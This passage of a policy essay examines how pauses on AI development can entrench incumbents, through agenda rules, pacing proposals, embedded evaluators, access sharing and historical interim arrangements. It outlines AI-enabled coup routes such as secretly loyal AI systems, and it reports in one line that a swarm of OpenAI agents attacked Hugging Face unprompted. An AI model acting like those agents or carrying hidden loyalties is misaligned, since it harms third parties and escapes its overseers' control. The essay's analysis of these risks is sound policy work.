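*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the term "nondecision" covers both deliberate, covert control and a general bias for which no particular person may be responsible. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because replacing a chairman who manipulates the agenda will not remove a bias that his successor shares. It matters less to the objection that waiting favours incumbents, because they can gain from a delay that nobody planned.

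### Rules for the reflection itself

The voting models take the voters as given, but the organisers of a long reflection would have to decide who counts as a participant. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes two camps that would probably disagree. One thinks great futures must be recognisably human in their values, and the other thinks they must be radically different, perhaps in their inhabitants as well as their values. A rule that admits only humans gives the first camp an advantage before anyone has argued for its view.

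A small change in membership can shift the median. If the five members who want 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 admit two more who want 9, the median moves from 5 to 7, though nobody has changed their mind.

Some of those affected could never ask to take part. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens cannot do this, and neither can people who might have existed but never will. Digital minds might not do it either, because their designers could make them never complain and even enjoy their servitude.

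The organisers would also have to choose which moral views to admit at the start. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests that many moral views would flourish in a viatopia, but some of those views forbid open debate, and somebody must decide how far to accommodate them. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thought that slight variations in how one person reflects could lead to violent disagreement. For example, the person might read world history, Western philosophy and Eastern philosophy in a different order, and each subject would affect how they understood the next.

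The same commenter wondered whether to reject any future values that people in 2026 would hate. That might protect later generations from a destructive ideology. But the commenter admitted that past civilisations with a similar rule would probably have locked in wives' obedience to their husbands.

Forethought expects that people could rely on superintelligent AI advisers with different training and personalities, which could drive apart people who began with similar views. It compares these people to politicians, who pick advisers that broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. Whoever drew up a list of approved advisers could therefore influence people's conclusions without forbidding any argument.

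Finally, someone has to decide what counts as agreement. Under majority rule, a majority could ban things that matter little to it and a great deal to a minority. Bargaining would give minorities more, but the result depends on what each side gets if there is no deal. In Nash bargaining, a standard model, the parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. If an incumbent and some outsiders divide 10 units and neither side would get anything without a deal, each side gets 5. If the incumbent would keep 6 without a deal and the outsiders nothing, they split the remaining 4 equally, and he ends up with 8. If a longer wait raises his 6 to 8, he ends up with 9.

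Forethought adds that the date can matter even if the balance of power does not change. Many people today might be satisfied with fairly little, because they mainly want things they will soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they may want as much as they can get of whatever is left.

### Whether everyone would reach the same answer

These rules would matter much less if everyone who reflected carefully ended up with the same view. A biased chairman could then delay the conclusion but not change it. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future, because he would eventually learn what was valuable and want to bring it about.

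Some evidence points to convergence. According to the World Values Survey, societies tend to become more secular and put more weight on self-expression as they grow richer. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic. Many moral disputes are also partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and advanced AI could help them find out who is right.

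But Forethought gives other explanations for the trend. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If people converge because they fear stronger neighbours, their agreement is weak evidence of what they would believe after free reflection. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, a pressure that could disappear once human labour has no economic value.

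People may agree now only because they have done so little reflection. Two people who leave the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument depends on whether there are moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are, careful people might all discover them. But the truth might be so strange that they would refuse to act on it, or would avoid learning it in case it changed what they wanted. If there are no such truths, people with different starting points have little reason to reach exactly the same view. Even two committed utilitarians would reach the same view only if they agreed on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

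People would also have to want to act on what they learned. Forethought puts the total wealth of billionaires at about 16 trillion dollars, which would yield 800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Billionaires give away around 50 billion a year, about 6 per cent of that income. This is weak evidence of how people with far greater wealth and much better advice would behave, but it hardly suggests that abundance makes people devote themselves to the general good.

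MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that widespread convergence is unlikely. They are more hopeful that some people will find the right view and trade with the others. The number of people who hold power therefore matters. Suppose that one person in a thousand would find the right view and act on it. If ten rulers are typical of everyone else, the chance that even one of them would do so is only about 1 per cent. Among ten thousand people with a share of power, several almost certainly would.

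There is only one human history to study, and the societies in it copied and conquered one another, so no one has compared the results of long reflection in separate civilisations. We therefore have too little evidence to dismiss the choice of procedure as unimportant.

More time would not necessarily help. Dai, who also worries about status and manipulation, argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that people overestimate their competence at philosophy. He doubts that AI systems would correct these flaws just by sincerely helping people to think. He also fears that collective overconfidence might lead people to end the process early. A lenient exit rule increases this danger, while a strict one makes a permanent veto more likely.

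Ord replied that he expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. This is plausible if anyone who sees a trap is free to say so and can get others to discuss it. But information can mislead as well as help. A commenter imagined someone trying to factor an enormous number. New information corrects his mistakes at first, but then a hypnotist convinces him that the answer is 2 × 2.

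### Expiry dates and reversed defaults

If incumbents can prolong a pause, one remedy is to give it an expiry date, so that it ends unless the members vote to renew it. The members would then need four votes out of five to continue the pause, rather than to end it.

| Members who want the pause to continue | Four votes needed to stop it | Four votes needed to continue it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Ends | Ends |
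| 2 or 3 | Continues | Ends |
| 4 or 5 | Continues | Continues |

The reversal changes only the middle row, where it moves the advantage from the pause's supporters to its opponents. Two members can now end a pause that the other three want to keep, whereas before, two could keep it going against the wishes of the rest. The opponents may also be incumbents, such as companies that already own the largest data centres and would benefit most from an early return to building. If the members decided a yes-or-no question by majority, with no abstentions, the default would make no difference.

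The default matters again if one person controls the proposal. The median voter still wants 4, and if every restriction lapses on the expiry date, the default is 10. An interim holder who wants 0 can propose renewing the pause in full, and the median voter will accept because 0 is closer to 4 than 10 is. The holder gets 0, just as she would have without an expiry date. If the only person who can make a proposal wants 10, he does nothing and lets the pause lapse. The median voter doesn't get 4 under either default, 0 or 10.

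Romer and Rosenthal gave a similar warning in 1978, when Congress was considering bills meant to eliminate wasteful spending by making federal programmes seek fresh approval at least every five years. If most legislators were unwilling to lose a programme and had no time to review it properly, the threat of a zero budget might help the agency get more money. An expiry date puts pressure on whoever holds power in the interim only if those voting on renewal can accept what happens when it passes.

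A more moderate default works better, as Oregon's safety net suggests. If the restrictions fell to 3 or 5 on the expiry date, instead of to 10, the result would lie between 3 and 5 whichever setter was in charge. But somebody would have to choose that default before the reflection, and it would protect voters less the further reflection moved the median voter away from it. If the median voter moved from 4 to 8, a default of 4 would let a setter who wanted 10 get 10, while one who wanted 0 could keep the restrictions at 4.

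Letting outsiders make proposals would do more in the simple case. If the board proposes 8 and an outsider proposes 4, 4 beats both the board's proposal and the default of 0. Outsiders could also force a vote when an interim holder would rather not have one. But a proposal helps little if the exit rule is too strict for it to pass. Under the four-fifths rule, the five members would stay at 3 no matter how many alternatives anyone suggested.

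Outsiders would also need the knowledge to use their rights. The encyclopedia article *Nondecision Making* recommends challenging a biased agenda through wider participation and better-informed participants. Someone would still have to decide how many supporters a proposal needed and the order of voting. In more complicated disputes, every option can lose to another by majority vote, as happened with the three voters, and whoever chooses the final vote regains much of the setter's power. Romer and Rosenthal noted that open competition between proposals may never settle on a result, while a controlled agenda always produces a decision.

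Another possible protection, drawn from the models that Ali and colleagues cite, is to let people reopen the question whenever they like. Throughout the wait, a society could, for example, let any later vote change the pause, the membership or the list of advisers. It could not do the same for a decision to settle the galaxy, which people postponed because they might be unable to undo it.

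## Who holds the AI systems in the meantime

Even if the rules for ending a pause are fair, one company may have much better AI than anyone else while the pause lasts. It could use that AI for research, for strategic advice, or to influence the people who will decide when the pause ends. Whether a pause creates or limits this advantage depends on what has to stop.

### Four things a pause can stop

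A developer trains a model, uses it inside the company and may later release it to the public. Developers and governments decide whether rivals can get the model, or the chips to build a similar one. People can halt any one of these activities while the others continue.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November 2026 to January so that it could improve security and alignment. Sales and small-scale research continued. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A developer that delays training waits longer for a better model but keeps everything it already has.

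Limits on internal use matter because a finished model can help build its successor, a process called recursive self-improvement that in its full form involves no humans. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a rule that Anthropic adopted in November as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that would make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Häggström wants development to stop altogether and finds the offer absurdly small. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off, so the rule would add 84 days in all. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief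 executive, has said the wait could grow over time.

A developer can also finish a model and keep it from the public. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He may well be right, because rivals had four more months to catch up. But Anthropic still had the model. Unless another rule prevents it, a company can use an unreleased model to do research or write software, which can be very valuable. When Amodei said in November that Claude was helping Anthropic to replace outside software with its own, shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

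Finally, a developer or a government can keep rivals away from advanced AI. Amodei supports limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as well as measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Governments can apply such limits to domestic companies too. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls.

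| What stops | What the leading developer keeps | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Its finished models and the income from them | Developers without a strong model |
| Internal use | The model, for use later | The leading developer |
| Public release | The model and its private uses | Customers and outside researchers |
| Rivals' access | Everything | Rivals |

Only a limit on internal use stops a company from using a model it has already built. People who want a pause to restrain incumbents therefore have the most reason to ask for this limit. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because it concerns what employees do with a system that nobody else can see.

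### The dispute over pacing

The question of who gains from a slowdown became a public quarrel in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps:

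1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in their way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support the same day. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two most powerful governments were hostile. President Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, and China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering.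 *China Daily*, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

Smaller AI companies feared that a freeze would favour the leaders. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* quotes David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source developer backed by the United Arab Emirates. He says that if the whole industry froze, whoever had the strongest model today would dominate the market. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a blanket slowdown under a private agreement would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power, capital and distribution.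 Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission, expected that rivals would have to sell themselves to an incumbent or close. The AI company Perplexity advised scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own market position.

Apart from Bedoya, these critics work for companies that a freeze could hurt, so they are no more disinterested than Amodei. Their objection also applies better to a freeze than to pacing, which Amodei wrote does not mean halting model training or technical progress. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, did propose a freeze. She wanted the United States and China to stop training and releasing new models until both could ensure that leading AI would not overtake human control.

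But Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a reassurance, presumably for companies and politicians afraid of falling behind. For a company already six months behind, it is close to an admission that the leaders expect to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's worry is genuine but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and that he will revise them if they ever hinder the company.

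Amodei answered part of this in a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He said that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He also argued that a company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, and can do so more strongly when it is ahead. This may be true, but it gives a leading company a moral reason to stay ahead as well as a commercial one, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which one it is acting on.

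On 18 September, four other critics, all of whom pay for AI subscriptions, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). They claim that the companies broke competition law by agreeing to slow down, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Huamani reports that they object to companies agreeing to replace individual accountability with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down on its own.

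The four companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss certain safety matters. Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement, since their leaders could have publicly praised the same essay without making one.

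The case depends on a point that supporters of slowdowns also stress, which is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, while companies that slow down together may lose very few. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a letter that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by July. The signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a joint slowdown. Coordination keeps cautious companies from losing customers to faster rivals, but it also removes some of the pressure that customers and competitors put on the leading companies, so the same agreement can look like a safety measure or a cartel.

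### A developer six months behind

Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader, as Bellamy says his institute is, and that the leader made 6 points of progress in those six months. Suppose also that AI speeds up AI research, so that each half-year brings twice as much progress as the one before. The leader will then gain 12 points in the next half-year and 24 in the one after. The follower, still six months behind, will gain 6 and then 12. The table shows where they stand after a year under different rules.

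| Rule for the next year | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Nobody may go beyond the leader's present level | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Everyone may gain 6 points per half-year | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| No limit, and AI speeds up research | 42 | 18 | 24 |

A freeze on everyone preserves the gap, as Bellamy fears. However, if both companies would otherwise have advanced at the same steady speed, the follower would still have been 6 points behind after a year. In that case, the follower loses only the chance to narrow the gap. It could still lose in other ways, because the leader can sell the strongest model for another year and spend the money on chips and staff.

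A cap on AI capability at the leader's present level closes the gap in about six months. This rule is less far-fetched than a ban that names particular companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. If that level is close to what the best model can already do, the leaders have to stop advancing while other developers catch up.

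This only works if the ceiling applies to training. If the leader has to stop releasing models but can keep building them, customers will see two equal products after six months. The leader will also have an unreleased model that is 6 points better if research continues at a steady pace, or 12 points better if research is accelerating.

Leaders in an AI race have a reason to resist a ceiling that rivals may ignore. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model that researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute made of a two-player race. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. Amodei would prevent this with controls on chips. If such controls halve the follower's speed, it needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's present level. But in the model, this outcome ends when the follower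 comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when its supply of chips falls.

Amodei's best answer to the smaller companies is in the last two rows. After a year, the follower is 6 points behind with a speed limit for everyone and 24 points behind without one. So if AI does speed up AI research, a follower should prefer a speed limit on everyone to no limit, and a ceiling to either. A lag measured in months can mislead, because the follower in the unlimited race is always six months behind, but six months contain four times as much progress at the end of the year as at the start.

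Waiting periods could help the follower too. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. If the law covered only the leader and delayed each new model by the full wait, the follower would make up its six-month lag in two or three generations. With Anthropic's present wait of 14 days, this would take about 13 generations. But according to Mynavi News, Amodei would apply his rules to companies at or near the frontier. A follower six months behind might therefore have to wait as well, in which case the law would not narrow the gap.

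The details of coverage matter as much for ordinary regulation. Lawfare notes that some provisions apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, to spare smaller labs. Startups dispute that such thresholds spare them. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objects to rules that target only labs rich enough to afford large legal teams. He thinks this approach lets incumbents write the rules and then shut out newcomers. A threshold may protect a company while it is small, then stop it just as it becomes a serious competitor.

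### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

The argument for a general speed limit depends on the assumption behind the table's last row. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for that assumption. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. AI adds little to the total while it can do only a small part of the work. Once its contribution rivals that of humans, total research effort should grow far faster, and the paper forecasts a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

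The direct evidence is thinner, and much of it comes from the developers. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". But a company could write most of its code with AI and still have to wait weeks for each training run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself predicts slower gains in fields that need expensive or slow experiments, and AI research is partly such a field. Amodei wrote in November that AI could not yet build its successor without people, though it might be able to soon.

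Current lags between developers do not settle who will hold the AI systems in the meantime. Amodei estimates that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Bellamy gives a lag of about six months for his open-source institute. In September, Alberto expected the other companies to have difficulty catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says that the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. This suggests that the two leaders had not pulled far ahead by then, although one ranking is weak evidence.

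Even exact figures for the lag would not show whether progress is steady or accelerating, because a follower could stay six months behind in either case. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much more the leader's model can do than the follower's, and whether that difference is growing. They would also need access to unreleased models, because a follower that compares only public products could think it was catching up while the real gap widened.

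### From the best model to political power

A commercial lead matters much more to a long reflection if it can become control over other people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence", which it treats as a separate danger from AI systems taking power for themselves.

Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups outlines three ways a small group might use AI to seize power. Obedient AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whom rulers still need. Someone could train a secret loyalty into systems that the army or the civil service later relied on. Or a few people could have sole use of the systems best at strategy, persuasion and cyberattack. Even a well-justified pause on public release produces something close to this last condition.

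Rapid change could make whoever holds the AI systems harder to supervise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of the twentieth century happening ten times faster, which would have shortened the Cuban Missile Crisis to 31 hours. At that pace, a legislature's 90-day review of a new technology would span as much change as two and a half years do now. Jordan Fisher, who writes about how AI could end liberty, argues that new laws would not be enough to restrain a government with superintelligence, because the people who enforce them would also need AI.

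Some doubt that a better model gives anyone this much power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances should count for so little. He is challenging the fear of a Chinese lead, but the question applies equally to companies. Anthropic's suspension of two of its best models to comply with export controls shows how much a developer still depends on its government. A lead of a few months in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of political power. The danger is greater if the lead grows quickly, or if the developer and the government act together, because they would then have both the AI systems and the authority to use force.

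Developers can also try to make their models refuse to help with power grabs. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even when Anthropic itself makes the request. Claude should consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. These tests draw heavily on existing institutions, although Anthropic adds that Claude may help people improve those institutions and that the aim is not merely to preserve the status quo. A model that follows this guidance might refuse to help with a coup, but it would have much less reason to refuse ordinary work for a company that is slowly and lawfully extending its lead. Anthropic can also rewrite the document.

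### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has kept its promise to wait. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for pretraining to begin. The New Indian Express similarly notes that, from the outside, a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks exactly like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

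On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and the use of internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how it designs its models. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed material, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

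UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those at the bottom, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish the results.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls the arrangement exactly the oversight that people have been asking for. Six people have about 60 working days between them in the 14-day waiting period, and would have about 385 if the wait were 90 days.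 That extra time is a better argument for the longer wait than any effect on competitors.

Evaluators' independence is a harder problem than their number. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Karpf worries about pay. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around 400,000 dollars a year, and he expects an evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work to apply for one eventually. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially, but evaluators who meet both conditions could still hope to work there.

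The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but says that the labs have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, since they have intellectual property to protect. That motive is reasonable, but withholding access also lets each company decide what evaluators can inspect.

METR's six staff can tell the public if Anthropic breaks a promise, but they cannot force it to comply, and Gyges notes that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority they have. Anthropic and Amodei both compare them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Karpf replies that bank examiners are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose enormous fines. Without those powers, he expects something closer to the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to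 stop its fraud.

Amodei's November proposals would supply some of the missing legal force. The law would require companies to accept embedded evaluators and let the authorities block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. This would protect much better against a developer that wanted to cheat, but it would also give the government a veto over the most powerful technology in the country. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes for pages about how to align AI without discussing how to align the officials who would hold the kill switch. During a long wait, those officials would be interim holders too, and somebody would have to supervise them.

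### Sharing access

Evaluators also don't help Bellamy or Frosst, because they can see the leader's model but cannot give it to anyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends a more direct remedy, keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across countries. It also recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no one country could cut off the others.

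Access to the leader's model could keep the gap from widening, even if the leader stayed ahead. In the unlimited race above, the leader gains 12 points in the first half-year and the follower gains 6, because the leader has a better model to help with its research. If the follower could also use that model, and had enough chips, it might gain 12 too, and the gap would stay at 6 points instead of growing to 12. A government could require developers to let approved outsiders use any model the developers use for their own research, at the same time and under the same safeguards. Courts, legislators, opposition parties and universities might need this access even more than rival companies do, because their job is to challenge whoever is in power.

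The main difficulty with wider access is misuse. In November, Anthropic was withholding new frontier models from general release until it became better at detecting people who use them to do harm, and wider access would undermine that precaution. Limiting access to a short list of trusted users reduces the danger but gives those users a new privilege. A developer that writes the list can leave out its critics, and a government that writes it may make the opposition wait a long time. Fortune's account of how the Trump administration released models in 2026 gives reason for concern about government control.

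People who only rent access also depend on the owner. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, everyone who relied on them lost access for weeks. Developers could end this dependence by publishing their models for anyone to download and run. But nobody can recall a model once other people have copies, so publishing one would be the kind of irreversible decision that the society had paused to avoid.

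## What became of past interim arrangements

Governments have often set up temporary arrangements and promised to replace them later. Some of these arrangements are old enough that we can tell whether the people in charge gave up their advantage. The United States lost its majority in the satellite organisation Intelsat within nine years. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council still have the veto they obtained in 1945. In the cases of the American slave trade and South Africa's move to democracy, the interim arrangement ended on time, but the incumbents kept much of what they had gained.

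### Intelsat

By the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in communications satellites. It could have built a global system alone, but it chose to share one, as MacAskill and Hadshar describe in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). American officials wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and more influence in developing countries, and a system imposed by one country would have worked against those aims. To save time, they negotiated with a small group of allies, who accepted terms that favoured the United States in return for a promise to renegotiate later. Forethought's plan for an international AGI project adopts this bargain.

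Intelsat members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system. MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1 per cent in 1964 and say that it could never fall below 50.5 per cent, because countries that joined later could hold no more than 17 per cent between them. The 60.1 and 50.5 figures do not quite fit, since 83 per cent of 60.1 is 49.9, just short of a majority. A floor of 50.5 per cent implies an opening share of nearly 61 per cent.

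The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave the allies some protection. It lists fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, that needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. For some of these, 8.5 extra votes were enough if sixty days passed without a decision. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so with their support the United States could eventually overcome European opposition on those matters. Comsat, a private company that the American government had set up for the purpose, managed the system day to day.

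Intelsat's interim agreement set a timetable for negotiating a permanent one. The governing committee had to report its recommendations by 1 January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and all parties were to aim for a new treaty in force by 1 January 1970. But the interim agreement had no expiry date, so by default the United States would keep its majority until a new agreement replaced it.

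The committee reported on time, in December 1968, and the conference opened the following February. The delegates took until May 1971 to agree on a text, which came into force in February 1973, three years late. Under Intelsat's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), no member of the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much its country used the satellites.

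The cap weakened the American veto. A substantive decision needed the support of at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes. A governor with 40 per cent could prevent that, because the others had only 60. But the board could also act if all but three of its governors agreed, however many votes they held. The United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to be certain of blocking a decision.

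Management changed hands more slowly. The new treaty allowed six years to set up an international executive, and Comsat kept managing the system until 1979. By then the United States had gotten most of what it had wanted in 1964. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the moon landing, the Soviet rival remained tiny, and Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade.

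It is harder to say why the United States kept its promise. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology, so they could not credibly walk away. But the Americans needed ground stations abroad to receive the signals, and other governments had to build or allow them. A global network that few countries joined would also have been bad for business and even worse as propaganda.

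The United States also had less to lose than one might infer from the voting figures. American officials had expected the permanent terms to be worse for them, so they had accepted the loss before they signed. Intelsat was a commercial service with some political importance, but the armed forces had their own satellites, so giving up control of Intelsat did not make the United States less safe.

### The United Nations Charter

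Smaller countries fought the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945 and lost. The political scientist Justin Haner, who supports a review, writes in Foreign Policy In Focus (2026) that they signed the Charter on condition that a conference would revisit the question within ten years. He quotes the American delegate John Foster Dulles, who said the Charter won acceptance only because it assured members of "an opportunity to review it in the light of experience".

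The text of Article 109, in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, is much weaker than Haner suggests. If no conference had met before the tenth annual session of the General Assembly, a proposal to hold one would go on the agenda of that session. The small countries had obtained only a vote by the members on whether to hold a conference.

The vote to call the conference was at least easy to win, since it needed only a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven of the eleven members of the Security Council, and no permanent member could veto it. But any change the conference recommended would take effect only if two thirds of all UN members ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Council.

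The tenth session came in 1955. Outside the Soviet bloc, Britain and France most strongly opposed deciding to hold a conference, according to the US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*. The United States favoured agreeing in principle to hold one without setting a date, and told its delegates to stay out of debates about what the Charter should say. A British draft from that September, in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission*, already proposed a conference "at an appropriate time".

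The Assembly adopted the same phrase on 21 November 1955 in its resolution *Proposal to call a General Conference of the Members* (1955), and appointed a committee of all the members to consider when the appropriate time might be. The Security Council agreed in December, in *Security Council resolution 110 (1955)*, by nine votes to one with one abstention. The Soviet Union cast the vote against but could not block the decision.

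The committee met in June 1957, elected its officers and on the same day recommended that it continue to exist and report again within two years. Sixty-seven members voted for this and none against, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1957). The Assembly passed further resolutions on the committee in 1959, 1961, 1962, 1963 and 1965. Ten years after its first meeting, the committee again recommended that it continue, this time with no date for reporting back, according to the Assembly's 1967 report of the same title. The Soviet delegate said there was no justification for a review.

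No conference to review the Charter had met by November 2026, as Ryan (2026) notes in *Reviewing the UN Charter*. The easier 1955 rule for calling one is no longer available, because the United Nations treats the Charter paragraph that contains it as already used. Calling a conference now takes the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and nine of the fifteen members of the Security Council.

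The permanent members were not solely to blame. They could not have vetoed a conference in 1955, and the State Department found that no substantial number of countries strongly wanted one. But many governments expected the Soviet Union to reject any change to the veto, so they saw little point in a conference that could not achieve its main purpose. The expected rejection at the final step discouraged them from taking the earlier steps that were open to them. As Bachrach and Baratz would have recognised, the lack of demand for a conference does not show how many governments were content.

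Outsiders' one real gain came in 1963, when the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members later ratified the change. Ryan thinks the many new UN members from former colonies changed how the permanent members weighed the decision.

Besides adding seats, the enlargement made the five permanent members more dependent on elected members' votes. Before it, a decision needed seven votes, so the permanent members needed two elected members to vote with them. Afterwards, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, a decision needed nine votes, so they needed four. The permanent members accepted that they would have to persuade more countries, but they kept their veto unchanged.

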